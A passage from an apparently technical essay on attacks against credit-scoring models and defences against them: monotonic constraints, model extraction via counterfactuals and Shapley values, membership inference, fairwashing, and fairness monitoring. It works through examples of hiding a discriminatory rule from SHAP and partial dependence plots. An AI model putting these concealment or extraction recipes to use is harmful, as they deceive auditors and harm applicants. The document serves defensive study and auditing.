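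The constraint removes accidental loopholes. Suppose a few past borrowers with incomes between 36 and 38 happened to repay well, so an unconstrained tree approves everyone in that range. The declined applicant, who earns 40, could get the loan by claiming 37, and few lenders would suspect an applicant of understating their income. A constrained model has no such loophole because it can't score 37 above 40 when everything else is equal.

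Security researchers use the same guarantee against malware. If adding content to a file can never lower a detector's maliciousness score, an attacker can't hide malicious code by adding harmless material. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) lists several published attacks of this type, including ones that insert content into PDF files or harmless code into Android apps.

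Monotonic models do less well when the attacker can delete content as well as insert it. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared them with models trained to withstand both insertions and deletions. The monotonic models had better guarantees against insertions, but the other models were more robust against unrestricted attacks.

### Manipulations that remain

In lending, the easy lies are to claim more income or less debt, and under a monotonic model neither can hurt an application. The lender's formula already satisfies both the income and debt constraints, and every false application in the earlier examples works on it. Monotonicity even helps an attacker find the threshold by repeated halving, because the decision can flip only once as income rises.

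Hall's notebooks confirm this for larger models. The constraints held in every scenario Hall tested in 2019, including those where altered inputs cut a customer's default probability from 59.5% to 2.7%. In the 2020 notebook, Hall tried over 130,000 altered versions of a made-up customer on a monotonic model and got predictions ranging from 12.7% to 65.0%. As before, the lowest predictions needed implausible inputs, including credit limits of at least 2.6 million Taiwan dollars, even though the highest limit in the data is 1 million.

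A second rule in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* fits the lender's problem better. If the model is highly confident that an input is malicious, changing any one feature that an attacker can easily alter must not reverse the decision. The lender could apply this rule to unverified income by capping its total effect on the logit at 2. An applicant with a 2% chance of repaying has a logit of about −3.9, so no claim about income could then get them approved. The declined applicant, at −0.45, could still get approved by lying. The cap would also reduce how much income helps honest high earners who don't prove it.

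Monotonic constraints might also limit some poisoning, but Hall's poisoning test doesn't show whether they do. Hall changed eight of the 30,000 credit card records, giving each customer an artificial repayment status of 1.5 months late and relabelling them from defaulted to repaid. A model trained on the changed data put those customers' default probabilities at 13% to 25%, compared with 55% to 60% under the clean model. A constrained model could not treat 1.5 months late as safer than one month late, all else equal. But Hall's code constrains only the clean model, so the comparison mixes the effects of poisoning the data and removing the constraints.

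### The price of the constraints

In *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020) measured how constraints affected model performance on about 200,000 American mortgages. Their models predicted which loans carried an unusually high interest rate. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high-rate loan above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

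| Model | AUC on mortgages | AUC on simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 0.828 | 0.847 |
| Boosted trees, monotonic | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Standard neural network | 0.871 | 0.850 |
| Explainable neural network | 0.868 | 0.851 |

The constraints lowered the boosted trees' score on the mortgages by 0.014, which means between one and two more wrongly ranked pairs in every hundred. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.5%, though the constrained model found more of the high-priced loans (68.4% compared with 63.4%). The explainable network in the last row has no monotonic constraints, but its design limits how features can combine so that people can plot what each part does. It scored almost as well as the standard network, and both networks outscored both sets of trees by more than 0.014.

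These figures measure a drawback but not any protection against attacks, because Gill and colleagues didn't attack any of the models. They suspected that the constrained trees relied too heavily on one feature, the size of the loan relative to the property's value. An inflated appraisal lowers that ratio, so a lender should verify dominant features like this one.

The loss also depends on choosing the right directions. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody had systematically measured the loss from choosing a wrong direction in credit models. In the 2019 notebook, Hall took each direction from the feature's correlation with default. For the oldest of six monthly bills, the correlation was −0.005, and with 30,000 customers chance alone typically produces about 0.006 in either direction. On almost no evidence, Hall therefore constrained the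 model so that a larger bill could never raise a customer's predicted risk. If a larger bill actually signals higher risk, the constraint itself creates an exploitable weakness.

Constraints have other uses that may justify their drawbacks. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that they stop a score from penalising borrowers for reducing their exposure and keep the reasons given for a refusal coherent, but they don't guarantee fairness between groups.

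A lender can run the missing security test on its own data. The O'Reilly book chapter *Red-Teaming XGBoost* sets up a standard model and one with constraints and strong L2 regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights. It uses them to demonstrate extraction, adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors. A lender following this design would also need a third model with the constraints alone to tell which of the two changes caused any difference in the results.

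## Can explanations help attackers or mislead auditors?

Shapley values, surrogate models and counterfactuals help a lender find weaknesses in its own model, but sharing these explanations outside the company is riskier. An applicant may use an explanation to copy the model, and a false explanation may mislead an auditor.

### What one counterfactual gives away

The declined applicant has an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 0.35. Suppose the endpoint returns the nearest counterfactual, the smallest overall change that would have led to an approval. The lender needs a common scale to compare changes in income with changes in the debt ratio. Suppose it counts 10 thousand of income, or 0.10 of debt ratio, as one step and measures distance in a straight line. The formula in steps is

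logit = −1.0 + 0.4 × income steps − 0.3 × debt steps

The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, and the weights point in exactly that direction. The nearest counterfactual is therefore

x′ = x + (shortfall / sum of squared weights) × weights

The applicant's shortfall is 0.45, and the squared weights add up to 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The applicant has to move 1.8 × (0.4, −0.3) = (0.72, −0.54) steps, to an income of 47.2 and a debt ratio of 0.296.

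An attacker who knows the scale can run this backwards. The step has the proportions 4 to −3, so the weights do too. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, where 4 × 4.72 − 3 × 2.96 = 10, so every other point on the boundary must also give 10. In ordinary units, this means

income needed for approval = 25 + 75 × debt ratio

Finding this boundary took about two dozen queries with yes-or-no decisions, but it takes only one honest application with a counterfactual. Someone who only wants the loan doesn't need to calculate the boundary, because the counterfactual is already a set of figures that the lender would approve.

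*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proved that one counterfactual reveals the boundary of any linear classifier, including logistic regression, however many features it has, if the distance measure is smooth. Distance measures with corners leak less. If the lender measures distance by adding up the changes in each feature, the nearest counterfactual raises income alone, to 51.25. This gives the attacker a point on the boundary but not its slope, and the attack then normally needs p + 1 counterfactuals for p features. Advice to change one thing is also easier to follow, so the lender may lose little by choosing this measure.

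Some lenders might prefer robust counterfactuals, which include a safety margin so that the advice still holds if the figures shift slightly. With a margin of half a step, the lender would tell the declined applicant to aim for an income of 51.2 and a debt ratio of 0.266. Otto and colleagues found that an attacker must pair each robust counterfactual with the ordinary decision on the same application, which doubles the number of queries. A declined applicant already knows that decision, which weakens their claim that this adds a layer of privacy. They also assume that the attacker knows the margin. If the lender keeps it secret, the attacker still learns the slope and can find the boundary's position by repeated halving.

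The proofs assume exact counterfactuals and features that can take any value, but many tools return only approximate counterfactuals, and applicants can't change their age.

Otto and colleagues also consider attackers who can't choose their queries, such as a broker who sees clients' decision letters. Suppose the lender approved an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.25, and declined one with 40 and 0.35. Any linear model that made both decisions must also decline an applicant with 20 and 0.45, because the change from the first applicant to the second lowered the score, and repeating that change lowers it again by the same amount. A standard optimisation program can check whether a new application's outcome follows from the letters collected so far.

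### Shapley values leak the weights too

An attacker can recover a linear model's weights by dividing each feature's Shapley value by the applicant's difference from the average for that feature. The declined applicant's income is 10 below average and has a Shapley value of −0.40, which gives a weight of 0.04. The debt ratio is 0.05 above average and has a Shapley value of −0.15, which gives a weight of −3.0.

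An attacker who doesn't know the averages can compare two responses. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.25, with Shapley values of +0.40 and +0.15. The two applicants' incomes differ by 20 and the Shapley values for income by 0.80, so the income coefficient is again 0.04. If the responses include the average score of 0.10, the attacker can also calculate the constant. Two responses would be enough even for a linear model with 100 features, provided the applicants differ in all of them. Copying that model from its probabilities takes 101 queries.

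Explanations can also expose an applicant's private data. Anyone who knows the formula and the averages can work out from an income value of −0.40 that the person earns 40. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) cites Luo and others, who reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values on leading commercial platforms. A lender should protect stored explanations as carefully as the applications.

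### Copying trees and forests exactly

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, extended counterfactual-based model extraction to decision trees. The attacker queries the centre of a region of the input space and requests the nearest counterfactual inside it. The answer reveals a threshold, so the attacker splits the region there and repeats this on both parts. If a region contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision.

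Suppose a decision tree approves applicants with an income of at least 45 and a debt ratio of at most 0.40. The attacker searches incomes from 0 to 100 and debt ratios from 0 to 1.

| Region searched | Centre | Nearest counterfactual | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50, 0.50 (declined) | 50, 0.40 | Threshold at a ratio of 0.40 |
| Ratio above 0.40 | 50, 0.70 (declined) | None | All declined |
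| Ratio up to 0.40 | 50, 0.20 (approved) | Just under 45, 0.20 | Threshold at an income of 45 |
| Ratio up to 0.40, income under 45 | 22.5, 0.20 (declined) | None | All declined |
| Ratio up to 0.40, income 45 or more | 72.5, 0.20 (approved) | None | All approved |

Five queries copy this tree exactly and prove that the copy is complete. In the worst case, the number of queries is

2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … − 1

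where s₁ is the number of thresholds on the first feature, and so on. That is 7 for a tree with one threshold on each of two features. With ten thresholds on each of five features, it is 322,101, while an attacker who already knew the tree and only wanted to confirm it would need 101. Khouna and colleagues proved that no attack that works by splitting regions can guarantee a better ratio between the two numbers.

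Real trees were much easier to copy. On datasets that included German credit records and Taiwanese credit card customers, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' tree method. It also copied random forests exactly, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had expected attackers to get only a rough copy of an ensemble. However, Khouna and colleagues tested forests only on COMPAS data with five features.

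An exact copy is guaranteed only if the attacker can choose the region that the endpoint searches and the endpoint returns the best counterfactual there. A refusal letter meets neither condition. Returning approximate counterfactuals would remove the guarantee, but it is a weak defence. Attackers who trained a surrogate on counterfactuals did better with approximate ones than with optimal ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

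### Who was in the training data

Explanations can also help with membership inference. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied attackers who already have a person's record and receive the model's explanation for it. Their attack measures how unevenly the explanation spreads across the features:

variance = Σ (φᵢ − average φ)²

Here φᵢ is the influence of feature i. If the variance is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, and explanations near the boundary tend to have higher variance. The attack can work even if the endpoint returns only a label and an explanation.

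Explanations based on gradients leaked significant information. Methods that query the model on many altered inputs resisted the attack better, but Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistic inputs these methods use, which can make the explanations less faithful. Explanations that show applicants the most influential training records leaked far more because they reveal the data directly. For datasets with many features, an attacker could reconstruct almost the entire training set. Members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence on the model.

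The lender in the running example is at less risk because the gradient of its model's logit is the same for every applicant, so the gradient's variance reveals nothing about membership. In experiments on synthetic data, Shokri and colleagues also found no link between variance and membership when the data had few features.

Later attacks are stronger, but the evidence comes from image classifiers, so the results may not hold for loan data. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) reports attacks that identify particular training images with few false alarms. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had reported. They then limited extreme attributions, added noise and hid some values, which cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by less than 3.3% on average.

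### Why lenders can't just withhold reasons

Withholding explanations would be the simplest protection, but American lenders can't do that. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough.

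The law does not require numbers, though. Regulation B's official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, and that a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against them. A notice that lists "income" and "debt ratio" can therefore be enough if those were the principal reasons.

| What a declined applicant receives | What it reveals about the formula | Responses needed to find the boundary |
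|---|---|---|
| The decision | One declined point | About two dozen |
| The decision and a ranked list of reasons | Also that income lowered the score more than debt did | Still many |
| A counterfactual that changes one feature | One point on the boundary | Two, at different debt ratios |
| The nearest counterfactual in a straight line | A point and the slope | One |
| Shapley values and the average score | The weights and the constant | One or two |

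Ranked reasons still leak some information about the model. At an income of 40, the order of the two reasons flips at a debt ratio of about 0.433, where both features lower the score by 0.40. An attacker who knows the averages and finds this point by repeated halving can work out the ratio of the two weights. The search takes a series of applications, each recorded in the lender's log.

I expect a short list of reasons to satisfy most applicants, but it gives them little to check. The commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. An applicant can't confirm this from two words in a letter, and even full numerical explanations can be false.

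### Fair on artificial inputs, unfair on real ones

LIME, a popular explanation tool, makes many altered copies of an application, scores them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, replaces some of the applicant's details with other people's. Both often produce combinations that no real applicant would have. A dishonest operator can train a classifier to recognise these artificial inputs, then use a harmless model for them and a discriminatory one for real people. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) reports that Slack and others demonstrated this against both tools in 2020.

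With the planted district rule, this might take little code. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.25 lives in a listed district, so the rule lowers the logit from 0.65 to −1.35. Suppose the application also states yearly debt payments, which are 15 both for this applicant and for the average applicant, who has an income of 50 and a ratio of 0.30. If SHAP combines an income of 60 with a ratio of 0.30, the payments should be 18, and if it combines 50 with 0.25, they should be 12.5. The stated payments are still 15 in both cases, so the insider's code can spot mixed records by multiplying income by debt ratio and comparing the result with the stated payments.

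For listed districts, the code subtracts 2 from the logit when the figures match and adds 4 when they don't. The district's Shapley value is the average change in the logit from adding the district before, between or after the other two features, with each position equally likely. Those changes are −2, +4 and −2, so the value is zero.

| Feature | With the plain district rule | With the disguised rule |
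|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Debt ratio | +0.15 | −0.85 |
| District | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.45 | −1.45 |

The total has to stay the same, so the missing 2 points move to income and the debt ratio. A careful auditor might wonder why someone with above-average income and below-average debts lost points for both, but a letter that lists "debt ratio" and "income" would look ordinary.

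Baniecki and Biecek describe averaging the results of several explanation methods as a defence, since an attacker may have prepared for only one. Averaging helps less if all the methods rely on the same kind of artificial input.

### Flattening a partial dependence plot

Xin and colleagues adapted the trick to partial dependence plots, which show a model's average prediction when one feature is set to the same value for everyone. In their guidelines, US insurance regulators expect insurers that use tree-based models to supply plots of how each feature relates to the prediction, so a false plot could mislead an official review.

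Their altered model is

a(x) = (1 − c(x)) × f(x) + c(x) × g(x)

The function f is the original discriminatory model. The classifier c returns 0 for realistic records and 1 for unrealistic ones, having learned the difference from real data and randomly generated records. The function g supplies whatever output makes the average come out as the attacker wants:

g = (desired average − (1 − λ) × average on realistic records) / λ

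Here λ is the share of records that become unrealistic at that point on the plot. Suppose an insurer wants to hide that its model predicts more claims for 20-year-olds. Setting everyone's age to 20 makes 40% of the records unrealistic, such as those listing 30 years of driving. If predictions for the realistic records average 0.16 and the insurer wants the plot to show 0.10, g must return (0.10 − 0.6 × 0.16) / 0.4 = 0.01 for the unrealistic ones.

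Xin and colleagues tested the attack on car insurance claims and COMPAS data. The plots made the models look neutral, while the models kept almost all their original predictions. An earlier attack poisoned the data behind the plot, which an auditor might notice, but this one leaves the data untouched.

The attack needs features that depend on each other. If only 2% of records became unrealistic, g would have to return −2.84, which is impossible for a probability. An auditor can also leave out unrealistic records or compare outcomes for real customers, because the discrimination remains.

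### Fairwashing with a surrogate

An operator can also leave the model alone and explain it with a more respectable surrogate. This is fairwashing. The surrogate might be a short rule list: decline if the debt ratio is above 0.45, otherwise approve if income is above 42, otherwise decline. The operator searches for a surrogate that imitates the model as closely as possible within a limit on unfairness:

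minimise disagreement(surrogate, model) subject to unfairness(surrogate) ≤ limit

A surrogate can agree with the model on almost everyone and still hide much of the discrimination. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in the comparison group and 450 of 1,000 in the protected group. A surrogate that approves 75 more people in the protected group, and otherwise copies every decision, has a fidelity of 96.25% and halves the gap. One that approves 150 more removes the gap and has a fidelity of 92.5%.

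In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021) tried to make unfair models look fairer by explaining them with rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions. Their clearest figures are for logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the model they explained.

| Dataset | Fidelity of the fairer surrogate |
|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Above 96% |
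| Census income | Above 92% |
| Taiwanese credit card customers | Above 90% |
| COMPAS | Above 81% |

The credit card result is less alarming than it looks because those models were only slightly unfair. On COMPAS, where the fairness gaps were much larger, fairwashing reduced fidelity more.

The operator builds the surrogate for a particular set of people, such as those who have complained. Aïvodji and colleagues found that it did about as well on other people, and that it also worked for other models trained on the same task. Auditors therefore can't rely on a drop in fidelity as a warning sign.

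*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) points out that many models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different features. This probably helps explain why surrogates that look fair are easy to find. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity surrogates. If some are fair and others very unfair, an auditor learns little from the one the operator chose to show.

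### The bouncer's excuse

*Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares a remote model to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. Someone who hears only one excuse can't tell whether it is true.

Their argument assumes that an operator must explain every decision and that the applicant can check whether the explanation fits both the application and the outcome. The operator first makes the discriminatory decision. It then builds a second model that uses only legitimate features and gives the same answer for this applicant, and explains that model instead. Such a model always exists because reversing all the answers of a legitimate model that would decline the applicant gives one that would approve them, so half of all possible legitimate models agree with any given decision.

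With a decision tree, the operator can delete each question about a forbidden feature and keep the branch the person followed. In the paper's example, a club admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. It tells a disguised 62-year-old that it doesn't let in people in disguise, and a disguised 49-year-old that it does. Each explanation sounds plausible by itself, but the two people would see the contradiction if they compared them.

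Le Merrer and Trédan call two people with the same legitimate features but different decisions an incoherent pair. A model that directly uses a forbidden feature always has at least one such pair. The applicant who exposed iTutorGroup's age rule by changing only a date of birth had found one.

Finding one can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit records and replaced supposedly forbidden features with those of other real people. The last column below is calculated from their detection rates.

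| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreign worker status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give higher totals, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but these totals correspond to a 99.9% chance rather than the 99% they state. Either way, one applicant could hardly submit that many loan applications, and a limit on queries would stop most attempts.

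Stronger discrimination is easier to catch. Suppose otherwise identical applicants have a 60% chance of approval in the comparison group and 45% in the protected group, and the lender never favours the protected group. Then 15% of pairs are incoherent, and 29 pairs give a 99% chance of finding one. Applicants could pool their results, but they would have to share private financial details. Finding no incoherent pair doesn't prove a lender is honest, and changing only ethnicity would miss a model that discriminates by postal district.

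An auditor with access to the lender's server and logs is in a much better position. They can take real applications, change only the district and run them through the production code. If they move the applicant with an income of 60 to an unlisted district, the logit rises by 2, from −1.35 to 0.65. The payments match the income and debt ratio in both versions, so the disguised rule treats both as real applications, which exposes the difference.

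## Do fairness tests and fair models reduce exposure?

An auditor can expose a planted rule by changing only the district on real applications, but someone first has to suspect that there is one. Routine fairness tests might raise that suspicion, as Hall suggested in 2019, if they show one group's approval rate suddenly falling.

### Watching approval rates as they happen

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points out that many companies learned their models were biased only from studies done after years of use. It proposes monitors, lightweight programs that run alongside the model and raise an alarm once the evidence of unfairness is strong enough.

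For each application, the monitor needs the date, the model version, the applicant's group and the final decision, including any changes staff made. It then tracks the adverse impact ratio over time. Suppose the lender receives 500 applications a month from each group. In March it approves 270 from the protected group and 300 from the comparison group, a ratio of 0.90. In April it approves 225 and 300, and the ratio drops to 0.75.

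The simplest trigger for a review is a fixed limit, such as a ratio below 0.80. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also catches smaller differences that persist. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses a version based on the gap between the two approval rates:

alarm score = previous alarm score + (gap − 0.11), but never below zero

An alarm score above 0.1 triggers an alert. With April's gap of 0.15, the score grows by 0.04 a month, so the alert comes in the third month. The paper tested this only on simulated drift.

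Choosing the alarm level is difficult. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on synthetic patient records for 16 diseases. The same alarm level produced false alarms in some simulated populations and missed real shifts in others, even though one program had generated all the populations. A lender therefore can't simply copy another lender's alarm level.

A reviewer who gets an alert should first run March's applications through April's model. If many decisions change, somebody has altered the model or the code. If they stay the same, the applicants or the inputs have probably changed.

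### How many decisions it takes

Approval rates also vary by chance, so a monitor needs enough decisions to recognise a real fall. Suppose the lender wants to notice a fall in one group's approval rate from 54% to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The number of decisions it needs from that group in each period is approximately

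n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% error, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. This gives 7.85 × (0.2484 + 0.2475) / 0.0081, or about 480 decisions before the fall and 480 after it. A lender with 100 applications a month from the group would need almost five months of data from before the fall and the same from after it. If it compared single months, it would detect the fall only about one time in four.

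The table applies the same formula to the two attacks described earlier. The last column assumes monthly checks and ignores random variation.

| Cause | Group's approval rate | Ratio afterwards | Decisions needed per period | CUSUM alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted rule that rejects 60 people | 57% to 51% | 0.85 | 1,080 | Never |
| Seven changed labels | 57% to 45% | 0.78 | 270 | Sixth month |
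| The fall in April | 54% to 45% | 0.75 | 480 | Third month |

The planted rule stays hidden because it leaves a gap of 0.09, which is within the CUSUM's tolerance. A lender whose gap is normally 0.03 would do better to measure changes from its own baseline. A long, stable history also helps, because a lender that already knows the group's normal rate is 54% needs only about 240 new decisions to notice a fall to 45%.

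Testing more often produces more false alarms. A lender that checks five groups every month runs 60 tests a year and should expect about three false alarms at the 5% level. It can divide the 5% by five to allow for the number of groups, but it then needs about 715 decisions per period instead of 480.

Fairness measures based on errors take even longer to calculate. To compare approval rates among people who would repay, the lender has to know who repaid. It learns this months later, and only for people it approved.

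### What group monitoring misses

One applicant who lies about income changes the approval rate of a group of 1,000 by at most 0.1 percentage points. Monitoring isn't designed to detect a change that small and won't detect it.

Small groups are a harder problem, because an attacker may target one. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of refusals needed to show a disparity. If a lender refuses 30% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least six refusals. At an overall refusal rate of 50%, it needs nine. At 90%, a group must have at least 35 members to show a disparity, even if all of them are refused. A lender that treated everyone alike would still refuse all 35 about 2.5% of the time.

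Some methods handle this uncertainty by giving small groups less weight. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses one by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A gap of 30 percentage points in a group that makes up 2% of applicants then counts as 0.006, less than a gap of 2 points in a group that makes up half (0.01). An attacker could therefore do severe harm to the smaller group without triggering an alarm. Better statistical tests can detect some differences in small groups that other tests miss. In simulations with 500 records, *FairTree* (2026) found that one test still detected differences reliably when the minority was a fifth of the sample, while another rarely did at any minority share.

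Monitoring also misses misuse that doesn't change decisions about real customers. Examples include using a photo filter to sort faces by ethnicity, as Cerreta and Costa did, and copying the lender's model by submitting made-up applications. Those applications can also distort the monitor's figures if the lender counts them as real.

An insider might falsify the answers that an auditor receives. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) tests an auditing method designed for this situation. On a linear model of COMPAS data, heavy tampering raised the method's average error in measuring unfairness only from 0.019 to 0.021. The tampering concealed unfairness from a competing method in one of only five runs, and never from the new method.

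### When nobody records the trait

US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, though mortgage lenders must collect this information for monitoring. Other lenders can estimate an applicant's group from surname and address, but errors in the estimates make a disparity look smaller.

Suppose the lender approves 45% of the protected group and 60% of the comparison group. Of the people it labels as protected, 80% really are, and of those it labels as comparison, 90% really are. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the labelled groups have approval rates of

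0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5%

The measured ratio is 0.82, while the true ratio is 0.75, so an alarm set at 0.80 does not go off. Detecting a fall from 54% to 45% in the real group would take about 750 decisions per period instead of 480.

The lender can also monitor a feature it does record, such as the postal district. If a planted rule cuts approvals in one district from 57% to 20%, the same formula gives about 23 decisions before and 23 after as enough to detect the change. Checking 200 districts at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms each time, but correcting for that raises the requirement only to about 60 before and 60 after. The check works well here because the lender happens to monitor the feature the attacker used. It would not expose a rule based on first names.

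Guessing wrongly about such features can also mislead a later investigation. Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic tool meant to explain a gap by adjusting features that may stand in for group membership. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When the researchers gave it the wrong features, it classified none of 48 cases correctly, and its output did not indicate the failure.

A lender can avoid these errors by asking applicants for the trait, where the law allows it. But Cresswell points out that collecting and storing sensitive traits for fairness tests exposes people to ordinary leaks and hacks. The lender could reduce that risk by storing the traits separately from the applications and giving only the monitoring team access to both.

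### Can removing bias remove what an attacker exploits?

A fairness intervention could help more directly by removing the difference between groups that an attack depends on. Cerreta and Costa argue that this is effective against their image-sorting attack if the difference comes from unbalanced training data. Retraining on better data, or with a fairness objective, would then reduce the difference the attacker can exploit.

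Debiasing helps little if the difference comes from the task itself. Cerreta and Costa's attack on the digit classifier worked because a model has to respond to shapes to read digits. A filter for indecent pictures may similarly have to respond to bare skin, which would make it hard to remove all information about skin colour without making the filter worse. Cerreta and Costa did not attack a debiased model, so this distinction is an untested argument. They also suggest that owners systematically alter images before launch and check whether the scores of different groups diverge, but they haven't tested that either.

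### Fairness and the decision boundary

Fairness interventions can also make a model easier to fool. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* with a model that uses one number to sort people into two equally common classes. In one version of their example, the first class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 5.

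The most accurate threshold, about 0.79, misclassifies 3.6% of the first class and 48% of the second. Equalizing the two error rates requires moving the threshold to −0.67, where both are 37%. Many members of the first class score near this new threshold, so the share of people within 0.1 of the threshold rises from 1.6% to 4.5%, and a small change to the input can flip almost three times as many decisions.

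Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks that classify images. Boundary errors, meaning correct answers that a small disturbance reverses, were up to 9% higher in the fairer models. Limiting how much any single mistake counts during training reduced the problem.

The result doesn't transfer easily to lending. In the proof, and on two of the three image datasets, the "groups" are the classes the model predicts. For a lender, those classes would be people who repay and people who default, not ethnic groups. The experiments also equalised error rates, whereas the adverse impact ratio compares approval rates.

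In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) come closer to a lender's situation. They predicted which of about 45,000 people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They combined adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The table gives the results under their strongest attack, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Men's lead in positive predictions | Men's lead among real high earners | Correct answers reversed |
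|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 14.0 points | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 16.1 points | 2.4% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with limit | 67.3% | 9.2 points | −2.7 points | 1.9% |
| Neural network, ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points | 18.6% |
| Neural network, adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points | 3.3% |
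| Neural network, adversarial with limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points | 3.0% |

Adding the fairness limit halved the gap in positive predictions and did not make the models easier to fool. This is evidence that fairness and robustness don't have to conflict. But the main comparison doesn't include a model with only the fairness limit, so a lender that adopts the limit without adversarial training could still become more vulnerable.

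Without any attack, the logistic regression's balanced accuracy also fell, from 76.5% with ordinary training to 69.1% with both measures. The negative numbers in the table mean that the models now recognised high-income women more often than high-income men. This reversal is clearer for the neural network, because the logistic regression's figure varied by about five points between runs. The attack could alter age and working hours as freely as reported investment gains, so its success rates don't measure what a real applicant could do.

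Attack methods can help make a model fairer. In *Ethical Adversaries*, Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020) generated inputs that a model misclassified and added them to its training data with the correct labels. At the same time, they trained the model to make protected traits harder for a second network to predict. The combination improved two fairness measures compared with existing methods on the COMPAS, German credit and Adult datasets.

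### Comparing the old model with the new one

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, studied how correcting a biased model affects privacy. They trained models on three collections of face photographs to predict whether a person was smiling (CelebA) or white (UTKFace and FairFace). To create bias, they used nine training photographs of one gender for every one of the other. They then produced a corrected model with fair mixup, which blends training examples from the two groups.

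On CelebA, the correction reduced the study's measure of the equalised-odds gap from 21.7 to 5.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 87.6% to 90.5%.

The researchers attacked each model separately, then repeated the attacks with access to both models' outputs. They used membership inference and gender attacks that try to infer a person's gender from the model's score. Random guessing would be right about half the time, except in the strict test, which counts how many training photographs an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 photographs that were not used in training.

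| Attack and dataset | Biased model only | Corrected model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, CelebA | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Membership, UTKFace | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Membership, FairFace | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| Strict membership test, CelebA | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Strict membership test, UTKFace | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Strict membership test, FairFace | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
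| Gender, CelebA | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Gender, UTKFace | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| Gender, FairFace | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |

The correction alone weakened every attack in the table. It lowered the model's confidence on most training photographs and made the two genders' scores more similar, so the attacker had less information to use.

Comparing the corrected model with the original reverses this advantage. Suppose two photographs both score 0.80 on the corrected model, but the first scored 0.95 before the correction and the second 0.80. The drop is a clue that the first photograph belonged to the majority group in the training data. A yes-or-no classifier normally gives an attacker a single number, and the original model supplies a second.

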